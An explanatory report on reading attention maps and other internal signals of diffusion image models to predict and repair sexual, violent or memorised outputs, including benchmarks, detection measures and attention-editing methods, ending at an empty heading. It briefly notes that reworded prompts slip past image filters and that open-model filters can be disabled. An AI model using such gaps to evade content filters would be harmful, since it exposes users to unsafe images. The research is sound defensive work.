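# Using the internal signals of text-to-image models to predict and repair unsafe images

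## How a prompt steers an image model and where its signals can be read

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written prompt. Many of the best-known models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. These models learn from very large collections of images, often gathered from the internet with little filtering, and they can generate pictures their operators do not want to distribute.

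Operators usually guard against unsafe images with two filters. A prompt filter checks the words before generation begins, and an output filter checks the finished picture before the user receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system with both. OpenAI tested its GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model on prompts it had designed to provoke violations. Of these attempts, 77.0% ended in a safe image, the filters stopped 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that no filter caught. For sexual content, the filters stopped 89.1% of attempts, so they provided most of the protection in that category and the generator provided very little.

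A prompt filter checks only the words, so it can miss an innocuous prompt that produces an unsafe picture. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "japanese body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) still lists unsafe images from seemingly harmless prompts among the field's main weaknesses. The News International, in *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), relayed a BBC report that small changes of wording could lead ChatGPT to produce such images.

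An output filter does not depend on the prompt's wording, but it runs only after the model has finished generating the image. It can withhold the image but does not show which part of the generation to change. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch the filter off. Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art apparently placed no restriction on generating images that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker withholds.

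The image is generated between the two filters, and a program can record many intermediate quantities during this process. The practical question is whether any of them can be used to predict an unsafe image early enough to stop it, or to decide where to intervene. The unsafe images considered here are sexual and violent images, whatever the prompt, and near-copies of training images. A filter that looks for nudity or blood will pass a near-copy that shows nothing offensive. Researchers also try to forecast whether an object named in the prompt will be missing from the picture. That failure is harmless, but it is a convenient test case because anyone can check the answer.

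### From prompt to picture

Generation starts with the text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, a language model, which together supply 333 token positions. More recent systems use much larger language models. Black Forest Labs (2025) coupled its FLUX.2 generator to a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, and *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a generator that takes its text signal from several layers of the language model Qwen3-VL. These encoders mix information between tokens, so the embedding of "shot" after "penalty" differs from the embedding of "shot" after "gun". An internal signal attached to one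 token therefore carries some information about the rest of the prompt.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller numerical form, the latent, and the diffusion model works on latents instead of pixels. To make a new picture, the program starts with a latent filled with noise, which is random numbers from a generator whose starting value is the seed. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) note in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that different seeds give drastically different pictures even for the same prompt.

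The denoiser, the network at the centre of the model, learns its task from training images with noise added. In the standard formulation, which Hua, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Diffusion Model*, set out in their survey, the noisy latent at noise level t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The denoiser receives z_t, the value of t and the prompt embeddings. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true ε.

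Sampling, the series of steps that produces an image, goes in the other direction. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler solves the equation above for z₀ to estimate the clean latent. A common sampler, DDIM, then adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level and repeats the procedure. It adds no new randomness, so the prompt, seed and settings determine the image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant, rectified flow, in which z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε and the network predicts the velocity ε − z₀. The sampler subtracts a small multiple of that velocity at each step. Azam and colleagues use 28 steps for FLUX.1-dev. Both methods give a provisional estimate of the image from the first step, though at high noise levels it is little more than a blur.

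After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Until then, an ordinary image classifier has no picture to examine. A check during sampling has to either decode a provisional latent, which takes extra time, or work directly on the model's internal numbers.

### Cross-attention and the attention map

The prompt acts on the latent at every step. In the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent and then enlarges it again, and the text enters through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes

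softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The layer computes the queries Q by multiplying the current features of the latent by a learned matrix, and the keys K and values V by multiplying the prompt embeddings by learned matrices. Q has one row for each image position, while K and V each have one row for each token. The product QKᵀ, where T denotes the transpose, is a table with a score for every pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each query and key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which gives positive weights that sum to one in each row. Multiplying by V gives each image position a weighted average of the token values, which the layer uses to update the features at that position.

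The attention map for a token is its column of weights, reshaped into an image. Hertz and colleagues define each entry as the weight given to token j's value at image position i.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three tokens, "dog", "ball" and "grass", and that their scores for one image patch, after division by √d, are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of about 0.665 for "dog", 0.245 for "ball" and 0.090 for "grass". The patch therefore appears bright on the map for "dog" and dark on the map for "grass".

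Two features of this calculation limit what an observer can learn from a map. First, the weights depend only on differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so a patch that matches none of the tokens well still distributes its full weight among them. Second, the weights don't take the values into account. If the value vector for "dog" has length 0.1 while the other two have length 1, the contributions to the update have lengths of about 0.067, 0.245 and 0.090, and the token with the brightest map contributes the least. This is the simplest reason to doubt a map's faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what caused the image. The map shows only how the layer divided its weight, and the effect on the picture also depends on the values and on everything the network computes afterwards.

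### Classifier-free guidance

Cross-attention alone gives the prompt a fairly weak hold on the picture, and most systems amplify it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the usual method. During training the procedure randomly replaces the condition (for these models, the caption) with an empty one, so that the same network learns to denoise with and without a prompt. During sampling the network runs both ways at every step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

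ε̂ = ε∅ + s(εp − ε∅)

Here εp is the noise prediction with the prompt, ε∅ is the prediction with the empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the sampler uses εp. Above 1, it moves past εp, further from ε∅. For example, if ε∅ = 0.2 and εp = 0.3 for one entry of the latent, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)εp − wε∅, so their w is s − 1, and a "guidance of 3" can mean different things in different papers. Schramowski and colleagues say s usually ranges up to 20, while Azam and colleagues use 4.5. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, higher values make images match the prompt more closely but reduce variety.

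The difference εp − ε∅ measures how strongly the prompt is moving the prediction at a given step, so it can be used as a signal for forecasting. Guidance can also change the finished picture without changing the first attention maps. In a model that makes two separate predictions, the maps from the first step are identical for s = 2 and s = 12, because the network receives the same noise and prompt, but the finished pictures can differ considerably. A forecast that uses only the first maps cannot account for the guidance scale unless the scale is fixed or supplied as another input.

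### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

In a U-Net, according to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), convolution handles local features, cross-attention brings in the text, and self-attention lets image positions exchange information. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) merged the two kinds of attention in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the work behind Stable Diffusion 3. Their diffusion transformer turns the latent into a sequence of image tokens, appends the text tokens, and performs one attention operation over the whole sequence, with separate learned weights for text and image. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists FLUX.1, Z-Image and Qwen-Image among the open models that have developed this design further. It also covers autoregressive models, which generate an image token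 by token. These have no denoising steps, so most of the timing discussed here does not apply to them.

*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) divides the joint table of scores into four blocks. The first relates image tokens to each other, and the second relates text tokens to each other. The third holds the scores of image queries against text keys and corresponds to the old cross-attention map. The fourth holds the scores of text queries against image keys. This block, which has no equivalent in the U-Net, lets the text representation take in information from the image as it forms.

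This changes what an attention weight means. In Stable Diffusion 3 at its standard size, 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens share one softmax. If the patch from the example also attends to 100 image tokens that each score 0, the total rises from 11.107 to 111.107, and the weights on the three words fall to about 0.067, 0.024 and 0.009. Their ratios stay the same, but each weight is a tenth of its former size. A threshold tuned on U-Net maps will therefore not carry over to a diffusion transformer, where a dim map may only mean that most of the patch's weight went to other patches.

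*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models also update the prompt embeddings at every layer, whereas a U-Net works from a fixed set. By a late layer, the vector at the position of "dog" may contain a good deal of information from the image and from other words. The paper also notes that raw maps cover only the tokens in the prompt. This seriously limits their use in safety work, because an innocuous prompt that leads to nudity has no token for nudity, and so no map of it.

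A prompt can also affect the image by a route other than attention. According to *SHIFT* (2026), FLUX.1 receives both the token embeddings and a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. The pooled vector controls scaling and gating inside the transformer blocks without passing through the attention weights. Stable Diffusion 3 has the same arrangement. Esser and colleagues say that the pooled vector retains only coarse information about the text, but this may be enough to tell a violent scene from a peaceful one. Recording every attention map in such a model therefore doesn't capture all of the prompt's effects.

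These models also produce many attention maps. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 24 blocks with 24 attention heads each (heads are attention calculations that run in parallel), which makes 576 maps per token at each step and 16,128 over 28 steps. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), a paper from the model's makers, the first 19 use separate weights for text and image, and the other 38 use shared weights for both. Most published heat maps are averages over heads, layers or steps, which can hide a single head that behaves differently from the rest.

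Reading the attention maps also slows image generation. Fast attention software never writes out the full table of weights, so a program that needs the table must use slower code. Shin and colleagues timed the fast and slow code on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, using 28 steps on one graphics card.

| Model | Denoiser | Text encoders | Attention | Seconds, fast code | Seconds, full maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
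| Stable Diffusion 1 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP | Separate | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | Two CLIP | Separate | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Transformer, 2 billion | Two CLIP, T5 | Joint | 7.1 | 20.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Transformer, 8 billion | Two CLIP, T5 | Joint | 24.7 | 60.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Transformer, 11.9 billion | CLIP, T5 | Joint | 27.8 | 36.8 |

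The slow version nearly triples the time for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and adds about a third for FLUX.1-dev. Shin and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by computing full maps in only five selected blocks. A safety monitor could do the same, or read the maps only during the first few steps. Otherwise, a check meant to save computation by stopping early could use more than it saves.

### When each signal first exists

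Studies of early warning differ in how early their warnings come, and what each study can claim depends on where its warning falls in the steps that generate an image.

| Moment | Signals that now exist |
|---|---|
| Before sampling | Prompt, text embeddings, seed, starting noise |
| During the first denoising pass | Attention maps and other activations, layer by layer |
| End of the first pass | Predicted noise or velocity, the guidance difference εp − ε∅, a first estimate of the clean latent |
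| Later steps | The same quantities again, and their change over time |
| After the last step | Final latent, then pixels |

Text embeddings take the least compute to obtain, but they are the same for every seed. A detector that reads only the embeddings must therefore classify all of a prompt's possible images the same way. If a prompt yields an unsafe image for four seeds out of ten, the detector will be wrong on at least four images in ten. Adding the seed removes this limit in principle, since with a sampler like DDIM the prompt and starting noise determine the image, but working out which image they determine is the computation the denoiser performs.

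Computing attention maps takes at least one pass through the denoiser, because the queries come from features that the denoiser computes from the noisy latent. A forecast from the first maps comes early, after one step of 28 or less than 4% of the denoising work, but not strictly "before sampling". A service that screens prompts on a separate machine can compute text embeddings there without loading the image generator, but it needs the generator to compute attention maps.

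Early signals can be informative even when the latent still looks like static. Hertz and colleagues observed that the structure of the image is already settled in the early steps. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports the same for Stable Diffusion, based on pictures of the denoising result at each step. The early pictures look like white noise to a person, but the layout and basic structure are already in place. Both observations concern composition. Whether a figure is clothed, or whether a red patch is paint or blood, may be settled later, so the best moment for a warning could depend on the kind of content. Early-interception detectors, which stop a generation partway, use different signals. The Wukong detector takes intermediate outputs of the U-Net from the early steps, while the one in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) takes the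 predicted noise, and neither needs attention maps.

### Benchmarks and measures

Most safety studies of these models use the same few tests. The most common set of prompts is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their method. They chose 26 keywords for seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected up to 250 prompts for each keyword from lexica.art, a site that stores prompts real users typed into Stable Diffusion. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of them as toxic, but classifiers judged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from them to be inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

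These figures are good evidence that word lists do not suffice, but they are less useful for judging a detector. The classifiers classed more than half of the images from I2P prompts as harmless, so a detector's reported accuracy will depend on whether a study labels every I2P prompt "unsafe" or labels each finished image. I2P also lacks a set of ordinary requests for counting false alarms, and its prompts were not written to evade a filter, as an attacker's would be.

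Studies often check the finished image with NudeNet, a classifier that detects exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, whereas Azam and colleagues also count breasts and buttocks, with a confidence threshold of 0.6, so the two papers' nudity rates are not comparable. NudeNet does not detect violence, or sexual content without exposed anatomy, so Azam and colleagues add a vision-language model as a second check. Schramowski and colleagues combined NudeNet with Q16, a broader classifier of inappropriate content, and estimate that the pair wrongly flags roughly 9% of harmless images. If a safety method reduces the measured rate to 9%, the images still flagged may be mostly classifier errors.

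The basic measures of a detector are its true-positive rate, the share of unsafe requests it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Neither rate shows how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 are unsafe, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 unsafe requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Many test sets contain equal numbers of unsafe and harmless prompts, and on those only about 5% of the same detector's alarms would be false.

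Two further measures show how a safety method affects ordinary images. The CLIP score is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the prompt. It is a coarse measure of how well the two match, and it can be misleading on unsafe prompts, because a successful repair should lower the score if the prompt asks for nudity. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. It describes the whole set, so it cannot show that a particular image is broken. Its value also depends on the network that extracts the statistics. Esser and colleagues computed it on CLIP features, so their values are not comparable with conventional FID values.

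FID can also differ from human judgements. The strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' safety method worsened FID on everyday captions from 14.43 to 18.76. In their user study, however, nearly 64% of judgements rated the altered images as equal to or better than the originals in quality.

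## Comparing attention maps with finished images

The simplest check on an attention map is to lay it over the finished picture and see whether the map for "dog" covers the dog. A map that fails this check is unlikely to help locate unsafe content. Researchers have mostly tested maps for animals, fruit and household objects, whose outlines are easy to agree on, so applying the results to nudity or violence relies on analogy.

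### DAAM, the 2022 starting point

Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 30 steps yields 3,840 maps for each word, at several resolutions. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, proposed a way to merge them, called diffusion attentive attribution maps or DAAM. The method enlarges every map to the size of the picture by bicubic interpolation, which fills in new pixels smoothly from their neighbours, and then adds the maps up:

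D_k[x, y] = Σ F̃_k[x, y]

Here F̃_k is one enlarged map for word k, and the sum runs over all heads, layers and steps. The result is a soft heat map, which DAAM turns into a sharp-edged mask by keeping each pixel whose value is at least a fraction τ of the map's maximum.

Tang and colleagues chose attention partly for convenience. Measuring how the image responds to changes in the input would be more direct, but computing gradients would take a separate backward pass for every pixel, and in pilot runs even small changes to the input produced very different images.

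DAAM's main test used 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 generated from captions with the nouns swapped at random. Two annotators outlined by hand every countable noun that appeared in each image. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the total area they cover. With τ = 0.4, DAAM's mean IoU was 60.7% on the ordinary captions and 58.3% on the swapped ones. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 60.7% when they share about 76% of their area. On the ordinary captions, a mask covering the whole image scored 21.1%, and CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects from text, scored 71.6%. DAAM's result is good given that it had no such training.

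The result shows only how well DAAM locates objects. The annotators outlined just the nouns present in each image, so the test has no case where the correct mask is empty. DAAM could not produce an empty mask anyway, because its threshold depends on each map's maximum and at least one pixel always passes. The test therefore provides no equivalent of a false-positive rate, which a safety detector would need.

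An action such as "running" can't be outlined in an image, so Tang and colleagues used human ratings to assess the attention maps for other kinds of words. They sampled 2,800 words, 200 from each of 14 parts of speech, and three crowd workers rated each map from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5). The researchers dropped a word if any rater found it too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Mean scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The raters saw each word beside its map, so they were judging whether the highlighting looked plausible. More than one map can look plausible for the same word.

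### Related nouns and stray adjectives

The attention maps for two nouns in a prompt overlap more when the nouns are similar. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". When the nouns belonged to the same category, their masks had a mean IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated nouns, and both objects appeared in 52% of images, compared with 61%. Both objects appeared in 72–78% of the images with low overlap (an IoU of 0.4 or less) but in only 10–36% of those with high overlap (0.6 or more).

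This suggests that attention maps could help predict a missing object, but these maps came from complete runs, too late to save any computation. An overlap cutoff would also depend on the type of prompt. In ordinary COCO captions, the maps for pairs of words with no grammatical relation overlapped by 47.5%, slightly more than those for the giraffe-and-zebra pairs.

Attention maps for adjectives spread beyond the objects they describe. In COCO captions, the mask for a descriptive adjective covered on average 78% of its noun's mask, while the noun's mask covered only 62% of the adjective's. To test whether adjectives also affect the rest of the image, Tang and colleagues took the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", held the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout, and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey and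 then wooden. Much unsafe content depends on adjectives, such as "bloody" or "naked". If the maps for these words spread in the same way, a repair that alters the whole marked region could change most of the scene.

### Choosing heads, layers and outputs

DAAM gives every head equal weight. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) introduced a way to find the heads that respond most to a given concept. The method uses 34 concepts, such as animals, each with ten example words. While Stable Diffusion 1 generates 2,100 varied images, the method samples one word per concept and computes, at each head and step, how much attention the image positions give to each word. The concept whose word has the highest average attention gets a point at that head. A concept's head relevance vector lists the share of its points that came from each of the 128 heads.

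Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, used these vectors to average only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. They generated 100 pictures of single animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used outlines from an automatic segmentation tool as the correct answers. At τ = 0.4, the selected heads reached a mean IoU of 77.7%, compared with 75.4% for DAAM and 61.7% for the 30 least relevant heads. The ranking does distinguish between heads, but the gain over DAAM is small and depends on how many heads are used. The score fell below DAAM's with 20 heads (70.0%) and with 40 (74.1%), and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same 100 images.

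Selecting heads may be more useful for diagnosis. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The heads for animals marked the animal, those for electronics marked the device, and DAAM's average marked both. This is a single example, but it shows that averaging can combine two meanings of a word.

Averaging attention maps over layers can have the same effect. In a tennis scene examined in *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025), the map for "racquets" highlighted the racquets in two layers and the net in the others. The map for "people" highlighted the player on court in one layer and the spectators in another.

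For diffusion transformers, Helbling and colleagues developed ConceptAttention, which builds maps from attention outputs (the weighted averages of values) instead of attention weights. The method passes extra tokens for chosen concepts through FLUX beside the prompt. These tokens attend to the image and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens don't attend to them, so the picture doesn't change. At each layer, the method computes the dot product between each patch's output and each concept's output. A softmax over the concepts and an average over layers give the final maps. Since a concept need not appear in the prompt, the method could in principle produce a map for nudity when the prompt is innocuous.

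The cleanest comparison is within FLUX. On 4,276 photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation, each mostly showing one object, maps built from the raw attention weights reached a mean IoU of 59.9%, while maps built from the attention outputs reached 71.0%. On PascalVOC, another benchmark, the scores were 54.8% and 76.5% for single-class photographs, and 27.0% and 51.4% for photographs with several classes. The outputs depend on the values as well as the weights, which may explain part of the gain, but maps built from the values alone scored only 29.7% on ImageNet-Segmentation.

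Raw attention weights may perform poorly partly because they were taken from poorly chosen layers. *Seg4Diff* (2025) took the weights from one well-chosen layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the ninth, and scored 89.2% on a 20-class version of PascalVOC, compared with 82.9% for an earlier method that refines attention maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5. These figures are not comparable with ConceptAttention's because the scoring differs. Both *Seg4Diff* and ConceptAttention were also given information about the correct answer. *Seg4Diff* used prompts that listed exactly the classes present. In ConceptAttention's single-object tests, Helbling and colleagues assumed the class was known and used each map's mean as the cutoff, so part of every picture counted as the object.

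*Seg4Diff* reports that when a prompt contained only padding, the meaningless tokens that fill unused positions, the maps for individual padding tokens still covered coherent regions, with different tokens covering different objects or parts. A sharp map therefore doesn't prove that the token's meaning is related to the region the map covers.

### Recognising an object without producing it

Many of these tests use existing photographs. The program encodes the photograph, adds noise, and passes it through the denoiser with some text. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested DAAM this way on COCO photographs, where it scored 35.4%. The table compares DAAM's results with those of later methods.

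| Study | Pictures | DAAM, mean IoU | Later method, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Generated from captions | 60.7% | – |
| Kong and colleagues | COCO photographs | 35.4% | 42.8% (attention plus an information measure) |
| Park and colleagues | Generated, one animal each | 75.4% | 77.7% (30 selected heads) |
| Helbling and colleagues | Photographs, one main object | 64.6% | 71.0% (ConceptAttention) |
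| Helbling and colleagues | Photographs, several classes | 11.0% | 51.4% (ConceptAttention) |

The studies ran DAAM on different versions of Stable Diffusion and scored it in different ways, so the rows are not a ranking. Still, DAAM's scores differ far more between tests than DAAM and its rivals differ within most tests. A high score on simple pictures is weak evidence of how well DAAM will do on crowded ones.

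In the photograph tests, the attention map for a word often highlights the matching object, even though the word cannot have produced an object that was already in the photograph. This can happen because the queries come from the picture, so a patch that already resembles a dog can score highly against "dog" whether or not the word put the dog there. During generation, the word may be shaping the object while the map also reflects what is already in the image, and comparing the highlighted region with the object's location cannot separate these two effects.

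Kong and colleagues showed the gap between attention maps and finished images by leaving words out of captions. Their alternative to attention, conditional mutual information, measures how much adding a word to the rest of the caption changes the model's noise prediction at each pixel, summed over noise levels. It was slightly worse than DAAM at outlining objects, scoring 33.6%. They then converted photographs to noise by running the sampler in reverse, and regenerated them with one word missing from the caption. In a picture of a woman in a hospital, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, but omitting the word had no effect, apparently because the rest of the caption implied a bed. Conditional mutual information for "bed" was low, which correctly reflected the word's lack of effect.

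Over a set of such edits, the information measure predicted the overall size of the change much better than attention did. Both predicted pixel-level changes well when the change was local and poorly when one word altered the whole picture. Deleting a flagged word from a prompt could fail for the same reason as the "bed" edit if the remaining words still imply the unsafe content.

### When the map follows colour

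A map can also highlight the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion classifiers, which label an existing picture by adding noise to it and choosing the prompt that gives the lowest noise-prediction error. It includes DAAM-style maps for "carrot", made with Stable Diffusion 2 from a picture of an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant. The map highlighted the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object".

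The map also followed colour in pictures with unnatural colours, so familiarity with orange carrots does not explain this. Fathi and colleagues then measured attention on the named object relative to the other object at each noise level, and found nearly identical patterns for natural and unnatural pictures. The prediction error, however, moved to the named object when the colours were unnatural. The text encoder mixes "purple" into the embedding of "carrot", which is one plausible cause of the colour effect, but the experiment does not isolate it.

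The result shows that the DAAM scores depend on the prompt matching the picture. It does not overturn them, because the test used existing pictures and a prompt that described one of them wrongly. But a safety monitor has to work even when prompt and picture don't match, for example when an innocuous prompt leads to a violent image. The problem may also extend to generation. When Fathi and colleagues ran all the denoising steps on a picture of a table and a round clock, with the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock while the table stayed much the same.

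### How maps change during sampling

An attention map summed over a whole run doesn't show how attention changed from step to step. In *D-Fusion*, Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025) examined the maps at individual steps for the prompt "a cat playing chess". In the early steps, before the layout had formed, the maps located the objects poorly. In the middle steps they marked the objects precisely, and in the late steps they concentrated on details such as the cat's face.

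Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, measured how attention changes during generation, using 60 prompts, 16 seeds per prompt and 30 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scaled each map to sum to one and computed its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when attention is spread out. An even spread over 4,096 positions gives 8.3, and one over 100 positions gives 4.6. They also measured how far each map moved from one step to the next. In their main worked example, attention was broad and shifted a lot at first, then settled, and changed little near the end. They divide the run into four phases but describe these as a reading aid. They make no claim about other models or samplers, and they warn against treating the maps as proof of cause.

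This timing is inconvenient for early interception. Helbling and colleagues likewise found that ConceptAttention outlined objects best at intermediate noise levels, so the most accurate maps may be available only after much of the sampling is done. *Diffusion Probe* (2026), however, reports that maps for object words settle quickly on a compact region, and shows an example from FLUX. Both findings can be true, since a map may be good enough to predict whether an object will appear before it is good enough to outline it.

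Prediction also requires a recognisable map for an object that will not appear, but reports of what such maps look like conflict. According to Hu and colleagues, the map for a missing cat has no clearly highlighted area, whereas in *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) the map for a missing frog highlights irrelevant parts of the picture. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that attention is concentrated when an object appears and diffuse when it is absent, but only in unedited models. In models edited to remove a concept, attention was concentrated where the removal had worked and scattered where the concept still appeared. In these edited models, a rule that treated a diffuse map as a sign of absence would therefore pass images that still contained the concept.

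## Editing attention and watching the image change

An attention map that matches the finished image may only reflect what the image already contains. To test whether attention affects the image, researchers generate the image twice with the same seed and settings, alter the attention during one of the runs, and compare the results. If the sampler adds no randomness, any difference between the two images comes from the alteration.

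### Prompt-to-Prompt

Hertz and colleagues devised Prompt-to-Prompt so that users could edit a generated picture by rewording its prompt. The method preserves the layout by feeding the first picture's attention maps into the generation of the second. Without this step, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" produced a cake with a completely different shape, even from the same starting noise. They built the method on Imagen, a Google model that generates a picture of 64 × 64 pixels and then enlarges it in two stages, and they edited attention only in the 64 × 64 stage.

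Two runs of the model start from the same noise, one with the source prompt and one with the edited prompt. The step number t counts down from T to 1, and each step has four parts:

1. The source run takes an ordinary denoising step, and the program saves its attention maps, M_t.
2. The denoiser processes the edited run's latent with the edited prompt, which gives that run's own maps, M*_t.
3. An edit function combines M_t and M*_t into a new set of maps, M̂_t.
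4. The edited run takes its denoising step with M̂_t in place of its own maps. The values V still come from the edited prompt.

In the earlier example, one patch gave weights of 0.665 to "dog", 0.245 to "ball" and 0.090 to "grass". If the edited prompt replaces "dog" with "cat", the patch takes 0.665 times the value vector for "cat". The layer adds cat features where the dog was, and the ball and grass stay roughly where they were.

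The edit function depends on the operation. For a word swap it is

M̂_t = M_t if t ≥ τ, and M*_t if t < τ

The number τ limits how many steps use the source maps. With 50 steps and τ = 11, the edited run uses the source maps for the first 40 steps and its own for the last ten. The limit matters when the two objects have different shapes. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and injected the source maps at every step, the model drew a bicycle. With no injection, the whole scene changed. They also suggest setting a separate limit for each word.

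For an added phrase, such as "children drawing of" in front of "a castle next to a river", the program first aligns the two prompts. Let A(j) be the position in the source prompt of the edited prompt's token j. For image position i,

M̂_t[i, j] = M_t[i, A(j)] if token j has a match, and M*_t[i, j] if it is new

Words shared by both prompts keep their original attention maps, and new words get theirs from the edited run. A user can also inject the maps of a single word. Hertz and colleagues did this for "butterfly" and kept the same butterfly while its surroundings changed.

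Re-weighting strengthens or weakens one chosen token j*, for example to put more or less snow on a "snowy mountain":

M̂_t[i, j] = c · M_t[i, j] if j = j*, and M_t[i, j] otherwise

The scale c runs from −2 to 2.

Hertz and colleagues give example pictures as evidence for all three operations. They also report that the method cannot move an existing object to another part of the picture, so it is much better for keeping a layout than for changing one.

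### What happens to the other weights

The re-weighting formula does not renormalise the weights to sum to one. In the example, doubling the weight of "ball" gives 0.665 for "dog", 0.489 for "ball" and 0.090 for "grass", a total of about 1.245. The patch takes in twice as much of the value for "ball" and as much as before of the other two. Renormalising would change the weights to 0.534, 0.393 and 0.072, so strengthening "ball" would weaken "dog" and "grass".

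With c = −2, the weight for "ball" is −0.489, so the layer subtracts 0.489 times the value vector for "ball" from the update. Softmax cannot produce a negative weight, so none occurred in training. Any change in the image therefore shows how the model responds to an unusual input, which may differ from how it uses the word in an ordinary run. Adding a phrase can also push a patch's total weight above 1. If a new token takes 0.2 of the weight in the edited run and the three old tokens keep their injected weights, which sum to 1, the total is 1.2.

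Other methods scale the scores before softmax, so the weights still sum to one. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) does this to prevent near-copies of training images. In the example, doubling the score for "ball" from 1 to 2 gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. But the result depends on the sign of the score. If the scores were −8, −9 and −10, which give the same starting weights, doubling −9 to −18 would reduce the weight of "ball" almost to zero. Two papers that both report "doubling the attention" to a word may therefore have made different edits.

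### What holds the layout in place

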